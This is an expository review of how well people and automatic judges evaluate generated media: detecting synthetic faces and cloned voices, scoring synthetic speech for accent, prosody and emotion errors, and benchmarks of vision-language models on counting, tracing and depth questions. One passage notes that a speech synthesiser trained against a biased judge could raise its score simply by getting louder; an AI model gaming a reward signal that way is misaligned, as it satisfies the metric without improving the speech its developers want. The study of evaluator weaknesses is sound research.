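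Skilled recognisers are the most accurate partners for an algorithm, but if they perceive faces in the same way, they may also make some of the same mistakes, which would complicate fusion. This would need a direct test, because agreement about similarity is only indirect evidence of shared errors. In CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), Dobolyi advises measuring how good each reviewer is, as one would with a model.

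### Synthetic faces that look more real than photographs

Most studies of synthetic faces use StyleGAN, a series of image generators from Nvidia. Each is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from photographs. Training the two against each other makes the images increasingly realistic.

Nightingale and Farid (2022) showed 315 people photographs of real faces and faces generated by StyleGAN2. The participants told them apart correctly 48% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A separate group received a short lesson on common artefacts and feedback after every answer, and was correct 59% of the time. Another group rated the synthetic faces as slightly more trustworthy than the real ones.

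Miller and colleagues (2023) found that people can do worse than chance at telling synthetic faces from real ones. Participants judged 66% of white synthetic faces to be human, but only 51% of photographs of white people. The researchers call this effect hyperrealism, and they did not find it for faces of other races. The least accurate participants also tended to be the most confident.

The leading explanation is that the generator learns the patterns that many faces share, so its output drifts toward the average. An average face is symmetrical, well proportioned and vaguely familiar, and viewers take these qualities as signs of a real person. Miller and colleagues supported this by collecting people's ratings of such qualities and giving them to a simple classifier, which separated real from synthetic faces with 94% accuracy. This suggests that people had perceived most of the information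 they needed to tell the faces apart but misinterpreted it.

University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* describes a study in which 126 adults aged 18 to 89 rated 80 faces, half of them synthetic, during a brain scan. They rated the synthetic faces as more real than the real ones, and the effect was stronger in older adults. The anterior insula, a region that helps people recognise important or suspicious information, was less active when they viewed synthetic faces. The reduced activity might lead people to trust the faces, or it might occur because the faces don't look suspicious. It can't explain the age difference, because activity in the region did not differ significantly between younger and older adults.

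Automatic detectors can do very well on the same images. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 2,203 students each rate 200 faces, half of them generated by StyleGAN2, and ran two existing detectors on the images. The researchers had removed synthetic faces with visible artefacts.

| | Synthetic faces called synthetic | Photographs called synthetic | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
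| People | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Neural-network detector | 97% | 3% | 97% |

The students called synthetic faces and photographs "synthetic" about equally often. Their average AUC was 0.53, barely above chance, although individuals ranged from 0.31 to 0.92. None of the measured traits, including analytical thinking and internet skills, predicted who would do well.

The network's results correspond to a d′ of about 3.8. But if 1% of the profile pictures on a website were synthetic, about three in four of the pictures it flagged would be real, unless the website set a stricter threshold. The other detector, which looks for statistical irregularities in the fine detail of an image, was right only 79% of the time. The researchers had chosen both because they were known to work on GAN images, so the 97% doesn't show how the network would do on images from other types of generator. On video, however,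 two other detectors did worse than people.

### Training people to spot them

Two approaches to training have produced quite different results. One teaches people to look for artefacts, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or hair that meets the forehead oddly. Gray and colleagues tested this on super-recognisers and ordinary viewers, using faces from the newer StyleGAN3. The training took about five minutes and covered six faces with labelled artefacts, then ten practice faces with feedback. Separate groups took the test with and without training. In the table, a positive criterion means a bias toward answering "real".

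| | Synthetic faces caught | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| Ordinary viewers, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary viewers, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 |

Untrained ordinary viewers did worse than chance (their d′ was negative), which is the hyperrealism effect again. Their averages imply that they called about 46% of the photographs synthetic, but only 31% of the synthetic faces.

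Training raised the share of synthetic faces that typical participants caught by 20 percentage points, but they still could not tell synthetic faces from photographs. They had stopped judging synthetic faces to be real more often than photographs, and had become readier to answer "synthetic" overall. Super-recognisers did learn to tell the difference, although their d′ of 0.74 corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.70.

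A second experiment showed that bias in favour of one answer cannot explain the super-recognisers' advantage. Participants saw a photograph and a synthetic face together and had to pick the synthetic one. Trained super-recognisers were right 64% of the time and trained ordinary viewers 48%. Training improved sensitivity by a similar amount in both groups. Super-recognisers should have gained less if they had already been looking for artefacts, so Gray and colleagues conclude that super-recognisers use other cues.

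Training people to spot artefacts can also make them too suspicious. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, which had 184 participants, the group given a short training session was only 2.8 percentage points more accurate than the untrained group. Trained participants appeared to get better at identifying synthetic faces but worse at identifying real ones. A more basic weakness of this training is that an artefact may disappear when developers update the generator, and a fraudster can discard any picture that has one.

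In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) taught people to use their overall impression of a face instead. The team, led from the Australian National University (ANU), directed participants' attention to six qualities: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. Synthetic faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive than real ones, and less distinctive, memorable and expressive. The researchers did not tell participants how to use these qualities.

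All 45 participants took a test before and after the training, with faces that had not appeared in the training. All improved, average accuracy nearly doubled, and the best came close to a perfect score. Their confidence also began to match their accuracy. A control study in which people took the test twice ruled out practice as the cause, and an online version of the training produced similar results.

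Accuracy can nearly double only if it starts at around 50% or lower. The gain therefore fits the idea that people already perceived the relevant differences and needed to learn what they meant. That would also explain why training in overall impressions worked so much better than training in artefacts, in which people look for small faults that many synthetic faces don't have. But the studies used different faces and tests, so their gains are not directly comparable.

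AIhub's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) reports that the training has worked on StyleGAN faces, but the researchers still need to find out whether it works on other synthetic faces. It is also unknown whether the benefit lasts, and they are trying to make the training shorter and its effects durable.

The cues may carry over to current generators because, as Macdonald (2026) explains in *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science*, these also learn from patterns across millions of images and drift toward the typical. But users can ask many current generators in words for a lopsided face or a bad photograph, which they could not do with StyleGAN. Gauthier (2026), in *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, used real webcam pictures and ChatGPT-4o faces that imitated poor webcam pictures, and argues that averageness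 does not sufficiently explain hyperrealism, which depends on the context. If so, training built on averageness may work less well on such generated images.

### Whether skill at one task carries over

Super-recognisers have a smaller advantage at spotting synthetic faces than their reputation suggests. In a 2026 study, 36 of them did only modestly better on average than 89 other people, according to Neuroscience News' *Uncanny Average*. They did far worse at this than they usually do at recognising real people, and some of the other participants outperformed them.

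One reason may be that the tasks require attention to different things. Matching depends on what distinguishes one person from another, and a synthetic face has such an identity even though the person doesn't exist. Uittenhove, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues conclude in *Synthetic and natural face identity processing share common mechanisms* that viewers process this identity with mechanisms they also use for real faces. A viewer can correctly decide that two synthetic pictures show the same "person" without suspecting that either is synthetic.

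The ability to spot synthetic faces may depend partly on a general skill at recognising objects. In *Domain-General Object Recognition Predicts Human Ability to Tell Real From AI-Generated Faces*, Chow and McGugin (2026) found that people who are good at recognising objects in general are also better at telling real faces from synthetic ones. They attribute the advantage to robust processing of difficult images, not to a better eye for artefacts.

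Learned evaluators are even more specialised. A network that matches faces does not also detect synthetic ones, or vice versa. A police force that recruits super-recognisers or buys a leading algorithm to match faces would have to test separately how well they spot synthetic faces before relying on them for that task.

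## Hearing errors in speech

Listeners hear much more in a short sentence than its words. *Beyond Naturalness* (Bamgbose, Shah et al., 2026) sorts what they notice into three levels. In single words, they notice wrong sounds and misplaced stress. Across a sentence, they follow the prosody, meaning its melody, emphasis, phrasing and pace. They also form an impression of the speaker, including the emotion, how lively the delivery is, whether the voice stays the same throughout, and whether a human could have produced the speech.

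Listeners can judge some things about a speaker from very little speech. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) notes that people rapidly form an impression of a person from the voice alone. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), participants heard two clips, about five seconds long on average, and said whether the same person was speaking. When both clips were real recordings of one person, the median participant always said yes. When they came from two people with similar voices, the median participant wrongly said yes 11% of the time. Neither study measured how quickly listeners notice a mistake such as a misplaced stress.

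### From a listening test to a predictor

To obtain a MOS for each clip in the Japanese accent experiment, Takagi and colleagues had 15 native speakers rate all 656 clips for naturalness, using a single score to cover both sound quality and prosody. The researchers mixed the different kinds of clip so that listeners would not get used to one kind of fault.

Training a MOS predictor takes several steps:

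1. The developer collects clips that listeners have already rated. The SOMOS collection, for example, has clips from 200 synthesis systems, all in the same voice.
2. A network converts each recording into a series of numbers. Some networks start from a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. Others use an encoder that has already learned general patterns from large amounts of unrated speech.
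3. A final layer reduces these numbers to a single score, which training brings closer to the clip's MOS.
4. The developer then correlates the predictor's scores with listeners' ratings on clips it has not seen, either clip by clip or after averaging all the clips from each system or condition. Averaging cancels many of the errors on single clips, so the second correlation is usually higher.

### Misplaced accents in Japanese

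Takagi and colleagues used a speech synthesiser that takes a high or low pitch label for every mora, a unit of Japanese about as long as a short syllable. They divided each sentence into accentual phrases and swapped the high and low labels within some of them, keeping the words and the voice the same. Four synthetic voices each spoke ten sentences in three versions, with labels swapped in none, 10–20% or 80–90% of the phrases.

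The same listeners and predictors also scored natural recordings that the researchers had damaged with noise, clipping (cutting off the peaks of the sound wave) or heavy MP3 compression. The table shows some results for three of the six predictors.

| | Listeners | UTMOS | NISQA | SHEET-MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural recording | 3.49 | 3.35 | 4.56 | 4.63 |
| With heavy noise | 1.57 | 1.53 | 2.24 | 2.92 |
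| With heavy clipping | 1.12 | 1.23 | 1.26 | 1.73 |
| As 8 kbps MP3 | 1.43 | 1.61 | 1.39 | 3.76 |
| Synthetic, no accents swapped | 4.00 | 3.44 | 3.81 | 4.63 |
| Synthetic, 10–20% swapped | 3.19 | 3.43 | 3.74 | 4.63 |
| Synthetic, 80–90% swapped | 2.16 | 3.47 | 3.84 | 4.63 |

Even the smaller number of accent errors lowered listeners' ratings by 0.8 points, about the difference between "good" and "fair" on the usual scale. The scores of all six predictors barely changed, and some were slightly higher for the worst version than for the correct one.

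The predictors did much better on damaged sound. Across the natural recordings and six kinds of damage, five predictors had a rank correlation with listeners of at least 0.86. Three of those reached 0.96, which with seven conditions means they put only one neighbouring pair in the wrong order. The exception was SHEET-MB at 0.75, mainly because it barely lowered its scores for MP3 compression. SHEET-BV, which has the same architecture but different training data, reached 0.96, so the training data probably explains the difference.

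Five of the predictors also gave lower scores to higher-pitched voices. Across natural recordings of 20 speakers, the correlation between score and average pitch was between −0.53 and −0.79 for these predictors, and −0.06 for listeners. SHEET-MB had the opposite bias (0.55), possibly because its training data included singing, in which high notes often get high ratings. Listeners gave higher ratings to speakers whose pitch varied more (0.48), but no predictor did. A developer who ranks voices by these scores could therefore reject a high voice that listeners like as much as a low one.

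None of the six predictors was trained on Japanese speech, though SHEET-MB's data included some Japanese singing. The lack of Japanese speech may explain part of their insensitivity to accents. Developers still use such predictors on many languages, and the accent-trained scorer by Kawamura and colleagues shows that a network can learn to detect accent errors. A test in English helps to determine whether the predictors miss errors because the language is unfamiliar or because of a more general weakness.

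### Ten kinds of error in English

Bamgbose and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow built such a test from 860 synthetic English utterances. They introduced ten kinds of errors. For instance, they put a comma in the middle of "my keys" to misplace a phrase break, and had a euphoric voice announce the death of a beloved dog to create the wrong emotion. Three linguists marked each utterance as faultless or faulty on each dimension, and the majority decided. For each dimension, half of the selected utterances were faulty.

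The researchers tested four MOS predictors and four audio-language judges. They measured agreement with the linguists using Kendall's τ, which is 0 when scores are unrelated to the labels and negative when faulty clips score higher. The highest possible τ is 1 for a judge that answers only "faultless" or "faulty", but about 0.71 for a predictor with finely graded scores when half the clips are labelled faulty, so equal τ values do not mean equal performance.

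The table gives τ for two MOS predictors and for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the judge that responded to the most dimensions. Gemini had a transcript in both columns. The first column of figures gives Krippendorff's α, which measures how much the linguists agreed with each other, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result, and a dash means the judge gave every clip the same answer.

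| Dimension | Linguists' α | UTMOSv2 | NISQA | Gemini, asked about naturalness | Gemini, asked about this dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sounds | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.41* | 0.36* |
| Stress within words | 0.82 | 0.09 | −0.05 | 0.31* | 0.18 |
| Intonation | 0.47 | 0.29* | 0.07 | 0.08 | – |
| Emphasis in the sentence | 0.66 | 0.20* | 0.14 | 0.23* | – |
| Phrase breaks | 0.73 | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.28* | 0.24 |
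| Speaking rate | 0.71 | 0.39* | 0.24* | 0.12 | 0.18* |
| Fitting emotion | 0.60 | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.26 | 0.46* |
| Expressiveness | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.35* | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| Same speaker throughout | 0.71 | 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.25* | 0.29* |
| Humanly possible voice | 0.71 | 0.31* | 0.38* | 0.24 | 0.14 |

No MOS predictor detected wrong sounds, wrong stress within words or misplaced phrase breaks, although linguists agreed well about all three. UTMOSv2 was trained on English speech and NISQA on English and German, so an unfamiliar language cannot fully explain the Japanese result. All the predictors did respond to the glitches that the researchers inserted to produce speech no human could make. One of the scores from Audiobox-Aesthetics, which rates production quality, was higher for clips in which one speaker's voice faded into another's (τ = −0.38).

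The linguists agreed only moderately on emphasis, emotion, intonation and expressiveness, so a low τ on these dimensions may partly reflect unreliable labels. When the researchers kept only the utterances on which all three linguists agreed, NISQA's τ for expressiveness rose from 0.35 to 0.64, which is close to the maximum. However, unanimous cases may be easier. The researchers had also made speech less expressive by altering pitch, loudness and vowel length, and NISQA may have responded to traces of that processing. Unreliable labels do not explain its poor results on word stress and phrase breaks.

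The audio-language judges' scores depended heavily on the prompt. Without a transcript, Gemini 3.5 Flash was insensitive to wrong sounds and word stress when the prompt asked only about naturalness. When the prompt described all ten dimensions but still asked for a single score, τ rose to 0.40 for sounds and 0.44 for stress. Gemini could evidently detect these errors but did not count them when asked only about naturalness.

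More detailed instructions did not always help. When prompted for ten separate scores, Qwen3-Omni and Step-Audio 2 Mini gave nearly every clip the top mark on nearly every dimension. Prompting for one dimension at a time helped Gemini with emotion but not with expressiveness. The highest τ for any judge under any prompt was 0.51, for Gemini 3.5 Flash on wrong sounds. That corresponds to at most 76% correct answers, compared with 50% for guessing. The audit contains hundreds of results, so some of the isolated statistically significant ones will be due to chance.

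The errors were deliberate, and most of the sentences were short. Bamgbose and colleagues expect subtler, naturally occurring errors to be harder to detect, so scores on everyday synthetic speech may be lower.

### Louder, wordier, happier

Besides missing errors, a judge can misjudge speech by rewarding something irrelevant. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested six speech judges by changing one property of a clip at a time. Five of the judges could compare two clips directly. The researchers also gave 60 of the pairs to 15 listeners. In the table, 50% means no preference.

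| Preference for | Five judges, average | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| The louder clip (+6 dB) | 58% | 61% |
| The wordier of two sentences with the same meaning | 71% | 55% |
| A happy delivery over a neutral one | 53% | 41% |
| A sad delivery over a neutral one | 40% | 22% |

Adding silence to the short sentence or repeating it did not make it win, so the judges' preference for wordier sentences was not simply a preference for longer clips. The judges' written explanations rarely mentioned the property that had changed the verdict, so a developer reading them would not discover the bias.

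Huo and colleagues also count the judges' preference for louder clips as a fault, since raising the volume does not improve the speech. But if quality means listeners' average opinion, the judges were right, because listeners preferred the louder clips too. Even so, a synthesiser trained on such a judge could raise its score just by getting louder, which is a good reason to equalise the volume before comparing clips.

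### Training better judges

For *SpeechJudge*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 69 annotators compare 99,000 pairs of synthetic speech clips for naturalness. The annotators fully agreed on only about half of the pairs. The researchers built a benchmark from 1,000 pairs with full agreement and a clear winner. Two widely used predictors of mean opinion scores, UTMOS and DNSMOS, chose the winner 54% and 58% of the time. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose it 69% of the time.

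The researchers then trained a reward model on other pairs. Gemini first wrote a reasoned verdict on each pair, and the new model learned to imitate the verdicts that matched the annotators' choices. On the remaining pairs, it learned by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for agreeing with people and −1 for disagreeing. It scored 77.2% on the benchmark, or 79.4% when the researchers took the majority of ten answers. It still sometimes preferred clean but robotic speech to lively speech with a little noise.

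Better synthesisers make the task harder. In *REAL*, Song, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to point to the moments in a recording that support its verdict. They tested it on 400 Chinese pairs from the SpeechJudge benchmark and 207 new pairs from four strong recent synthesisers. The recordings in the new pairs differed from each other more subtly.

| Judge | Clear differences | Subtle differences |
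|---|---|---|
| REAL-Judge | 84% | 65% |
| SpeechJudge | 83% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | 80% | 68% |

With 207 pairs, gaps of two or three points between judges mean little, but all four judges lost at least 12 points. People still did somewhat better. Song and colleagues kept only pairs on which at least seven of ten annotators agreed, so the average annotator must have sided with the majority at least 70% of the time. REAL-Judge was more useful for comparing whole systems, as it ranked the four synthesisers in the same order as people. For two of them, though, its estimated win rate was off by 13 to 15 percentage points.

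Learned evaluators do worst where human listeners disagree. In *SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), native Japanese listeners compared pairs of clips, with three votes per pair. A single listener matched the majority 86% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro matched it 71% of the time. The comparison favours the listener because their own vote counts towards the majority. The researchers also trained a smaller model on machine-written verdicts, and it was right on 82% of the pairs with a unanimous vote. On pairs with a split vote it was right only 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

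Other researchers train models to predict ratings instead of choosing between clips. *GSRM* (Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents the generative speech reward model (GSRM), which was trained on explanations based on the measured pitch, loudness and length of each vowel. On conversations from a system not used in training, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with people's ratings, compared with between 0.16 and 0.25 for NISQA and UTMOSv2. On the main test set, the correlations for NISQA and UTMOSv2 were negative. Leaving out the pitch measurements lowered GSRM's correlation by more than 0.12, which fits the other evidence that predictors miss pitch errors.

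GSRM's correlation of 0.47 with the panel's average rating is well above those of the older predictors but still far below the 0.83 or so that a perfect predictor would reach. Shen and colleagues describe 0.47 as close to human consistency, because the average ratings of two halves of the panel correlated at 0.53. But 0.53 is too low a benchmark, because the average of the whole panel is more reliable than that of either half. The standard correction puts the limit at about √[2r/(1 + r)], which is 0.83 for r = 0.53.

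GSRM was nonetheless good enough to improve a speech system. Shen and colleagues used its scores as the reward in further training of a conversational model, and human raters found the new version more natural in 82% of comparisons and the old one in 12%. Because people judged the results, the improvement was not just a higher score from the reward model.

A general audio-language model can also be trained to predict MOS. In *Scalable Audio-LLM System for Speech MOS Evaluation*, Kokkinis, Kakoulidis and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen2-Audio. Before training, its scores had almost no correlation with listeners' ratings, and when it compared two clips, it always chose the first. After training on SOMOS, it reached a correlation of 0.65 on other SOMOS clips, against 0.43 for UTMOSv2. A version trained to put the score in a sentence reached only 0.04. All the clips have the same voice, so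 the result may not hold for other voices.

*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) reports that an audio-language judge without special training agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other on five of eight dimensions. On natural conversations, however, people's ratings were nearly all close to the top of the scale, and the correlation between raters never exceeded 0.27. Because the raters barely agreed on a ranking, matching them is weak evidence of the judge's skill.

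### How often cloned voices fool people

People are much less reliable at hearing that a voice is synthetic than at hearing that an accent is wrong. Barrington and colleagues cloned 220 voices with a commercial service from ElevenLabs. Participants who heard a real clip of a speaker and a clone of the same speaker judged the two to be the same person about 80% of the time. Another 300 participants, who judged single clips, called 39% of the clones real and 33% of the real voices synthetic. They did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech.

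In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran a larger test as an online game, with 1,768 players and fakes from 138 systems. Players identified 71% of the fakes overall but only 61% of those from commercial services. They received feedback after every answer, and their accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after fifteen, then levelled off after about twenty. The table compares this game with a 2021 version and with the study of ElevenLabs clones. The values of d′ and the criterion are calculated from the average percentages, and a negative criterion means a bias towards answering "fake".

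| | Fakes called fake | Real voices called real | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online game, 2021 | 72.9% | 72.7% | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| Online game, 2026 | 71.2% | 64.1% | 0.92 | −0.10 |
| ElevenLabs clones, 2025 | 60.8% | 67.4% | 0.73 | 0.09 |

Since the 2021 game, players have become less able to tell fake speech from real, probably because the newer fakes are better. They have also become a little readier to answer "fake", but this accounts for less of the change in their results. Müller and Choong conclude instead that people are no worse at hearing the faults of synthetic speech but have come to distrust real recordings. If players had only become more suspicious, they would have caught more fakes than in 2021, about 80% of them, but they caught slightly fewer. The 2021 game had fakes from only 13 systems, so the two versions also differ in difficulty.

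Results vary greatly with the material. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites a study in which people detected only 16% of recordings that mixed real and fake speech. Synthetic faces can strike people as more real than actual faces, but cloned voices do not seem to have this effect. Lavan and colleagues looked for it with 40 clones and 40 human voices and did not find it, although the clones could sound as real as the human recordings. They had removed breaths and hesitations from all the clips, which may have made the human voices sound less human.

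### Automatic detectors on unfamiliar recordings

Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time on the clips in the 2026 game, compared with 69% for the players. Its accuracy fell to about 84% on two families of synthesisers, one of which works like a language model and also produced some of the fakes that people found hardest to detect. The detector's training data included public collections, and most of the fakes in the game also came from public collections, so the training data may have included speech from some of the same synthesisers.

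Fake-speech detectors often fail on recordings that differ from their training data. *DetectZoo* (2026) found that six detectors all had AUCs above 0.978, where 1 is perfect, on the standard ASVspoof 2019 collection, which is typical of older benchmarks. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector's threshold is set so that it misses the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags among real recordings. Guessing gives 50%. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) lists a detector with an equal error rate of 0.03% on one outside collection and 32% on another, so even good results on one unfamiliar collection don't guarantee good results on others.

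Recordings from actual use are even harder to classify. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper from a company that sells a detector, cites a test on social-media fakes in 14 languages in which eleven academic detectors had equal error rates between 40% and 50%. In another test it cites, people played recordings through loudspeakers and re-recorded them, and error rates ranged from 38% to 56%. The best of eight commercial detectors correctly classified 89% of real and fake recordings that circulated in 2024.

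Outdated training data is one likely cause. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), from the same company, reports that most freely available detectors were trained on speech from synthesisers built in 2018 or earlier. On a test of current cloned voices, nine of eleven such detectors were right between 48% and 63% of the time, and one labelled every clip fake. The company has an interest in making free detectors look bad, but an independent firm, Podonos, ran that test.

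Players in the 2026 game were right more often than most of these free detectors, but they judged different clips. For a fair comparison, listeners would need to judge the same social-media and re-recorded clips on which the detectors fail.

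## Everyday visual questions that people find easy

Most people can follow one rope through a tangle, count the mugs on a table or tell which of two parked cars is nearer. General-purpose vision-language models still get many such questions wrong, and four benchmarks from 2026 measure how often.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents ActiveVision, which tests counting, tracing and comparing in crowded pictures. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains questions about things a scene implies, such as whether a car would fit into a gap. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collects short questions on tasks ranging from counting to reading distorted text. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably models answer simple questions, 58% of which include an image.

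| Benchmark | Questions | People | Best model in the paper | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveVision | 85 | 96.1% | GPT-5.5, 10.6% | one try |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | 522 | 93.1% | GPT-6 Astra, 53.6% | one try |
| HumanSightBench | 2,876 | no separate score | GPT-6 Astra, 65.6% | any of three tries |
| Humanity's First Exam | 544 | 90.8%, on a quarter of the questions | GPT-6.2 Astra, 97.8% | one try |

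The best model scores range from 10.6% to 97.8%. Much of that spread comes from how the researchers chose and scored the questions, so no single figure measures how far models trail people.

### Counting, tracing and comparing

ActiveVision has 17 tasks with five pictures each. For each picture, a program draws random shapes and curves, which determine the correct answer. An image generator then turns the drawing into a realistic scene, for instance by making tangled loops into ropes on driftwood. The shapes are too irregular to describe briefly, so a solver has to keep looking back at the picture.

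Three people averaged 96.1% and took 34 seconds per question. GPT-5.5 answered 9 of the 85 questions correctly and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. With so few questions, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 6% to 19%. This makes the ranking of the models uncertain, but the gap between models and people is far too large to be due to chance. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 got two questions right, the same number as when it didn't receive the pictures.

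The models' counts fell further short as the number of objects grew. When they had to list the points or colours along a curve, they usually went wrong within the first two steps, and no model completed any list correctly. The scoring gave no partial credit, even for a count that was off by one, so the scores understate how much the models could see.

Two of the comparison tasks asked which parts of a pair of panels differed. At medium or higher reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 missed every real difference and never raised a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a response bias, but poor sensitivity is also involved. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 reported differences more often, catching 27% of the real ones but also flagging 21% of the identical panels, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.2.

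Models do better when there is less to trace. In *Visual Scaffolding* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 was right 87% of the time on pictures with three crossing curves and 50% of the time on pictures with six or seven. HumanSightBench has only 25 line-tracing questions, and the newer GPT-6 Astra solved 84% of them in at least one of three tries.

Models look weaker at counting. None solved more than 27.5% of HumanSightBench's 131 counting questions, even with three tries. However, some of these questions are not clearly easy for people. One asks how many rings in a picture have exactly the same colour as a marked ring, and the answer is 106. The human reviewers had 60 seconds per question, so they would have had to count almost two rings per second. GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121.

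Training on the task can help a lot. Shao and colleagues let a small open model, with about four billion parameters, bring image details back into its reasoning, and trained it on 32,000 counting and 40,000 tracing examples. It then scored 66% on their counting test, compared with 22% for GPT-5.5, and 73% on tracing, compared with 69%. Such a network can therefore learn to do much better, as the speech scorer did once its training included accent errors. Because the training pictures resembled the test pictures, though, the result doesn't show a general ability to count.

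### Depth and other things a scene implies

A photograph is flat, so a sign can appear directly above another object while being several metres behind it. Humanity's Sixth Sense includes a question about whether the "T" on a Wal-Mart storefront would land on a stop sign if it fell straight down. The correct answer is no, but GPT-6 Astra answered yes because the two line up in the picture.

Guo and colleagues asked about physical space, past and future events, social situations and patterns in 288 images and 234 videos. Authors wrote 3,466 questions, and three rounds of review reduced them to 522. Reviewers rejected questions on which people disagreed and questions that could be answered by zooming in on the right spot, so the benchmark focuses on what viewers infer from what they see rather than on simple searches for small details.

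Twenty people averaged 93.1%, while the best of the 25 models in the paper, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. On the physical and spatial questions, people scored 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra again scored 53.6%. Without the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6%, so it could not have guessed most answers from the wording. For the social questions, the correct answer is the one the reviewers agreed on, which Guo and colleagues accept may not be the truth about the people shown.

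To find out why models failed, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 assign a cause to each of 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models. It attributed 53% to misreading something visible, 41% to missing something the scene only implied and 5% to faulty reasoning. Among the wrong answers about images, 15% came from treating objects that overlap in the picture as aligned in space, and 16% from misjudging size, distance or fit. Among those about videos, the most common cause, at 28%, was missing the decisive cue. Claude worked from the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, so these causes are informed guesses.

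### Consistency across tries and variants

Humanity's First Exam contains 136 families of four questions. Each family has an original question, called the seed, and three variants that change details such as names, colours or layout but require the same skill. A model answers every question six times. If it is right cⱼ times on question j, its consistency score for the family is

R = Πⱼ C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4)

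where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n, and the product runs over the four questions. R is the chance that four answers drawn at random for each question, 16 in all, are all correct. Suppose a model answers three questions correctly every time and the fourth five times out of six. It has given 23 correct answers out of 24, or 96%, but its R is only 1/3.

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their consistency averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency, at 92.4%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would have given a consistency of about 70%. Instead, its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong, often while it answers the other three questions in the family correctly every time. So a model can count the mugs correctly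 in one picture and nearly always fail on another that looks no harder.

These results don't show that people are more reliable than the best models. Four people answered each seed, and individually they were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the top models' accuracy on the full set. Nobody tested people on the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly. If their errors were random, a person with 90.8% accuracy would answer all 16 questions correctly in only about one family in five.

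People and models still differ in which kinds of question they answer best. On the full pool of candidate seeds, people were most accurate on visual questions (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and rule-following (76%). The 18 models averaged 83% on the visual seeds in the final set and 98% on the mathematical ones. Because the question sets differ, only the ranking of categories can be compared, not the percentages. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest kinds of question for people and among the hardest for models. One model classified 73% of all wrong answers as errors of visual perception.

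### How the choice of questions exaggerates the gap

Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered well. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, and filtered the variants similarly. Failure rates on questions chosen this way overstate how often models fail in everyday use.

The size of the distortion depends on how many questions the researchers discarded. Suppose screening removed a share s of the candidates, and a model would have solved all of those. If its accuracy on the remaining questions is a, its accuracy on the whole pool would have been

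A = s + (1 − s)a

GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on HumanSightBench is 65.6%. Assuming it would answer every question removed by the screening correctly, its accuracy on the full set of candidates would be 83% if the screening removed half of them and 97% if it removed nine in ten. Su and colleagues don't report how many questions they removed or which models they used for screening, so readers can't calculate an everyday error rate from the 65.6% score.

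Screening also biases the results against the models used for it, because it keeps only questions that those models got wrong. This matters less for Humanity's First Exam, because 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers finished writing the questions.

Selection raises the human figures too. HumanSightBench includes only questions that three reviewers all answered correctly, so it has no separate human score. In Humanity's First Exam, individuals were right 80.3% of the time across all 315 candidate seeds. This rose to 90.8% after the researchers dropped unclear questions and those that fewer than three of the four people had solved. That rule guaranteed a score of at least 75%. Because the researchers used the same answers to choose the questions and calculate the score, a new group of people would probably do slightly worse.

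The other two papers don't describe any screening for questions that models failed. ActiveVision's pictures are randomly generated, so its gap of 85 percentage points is the best evidence of a large difference between people and models. But the researchers chose its 17 tasks because they expected them to be hard for models, so other tasks could produce a much smaller gap. The human score also comes from only three people.

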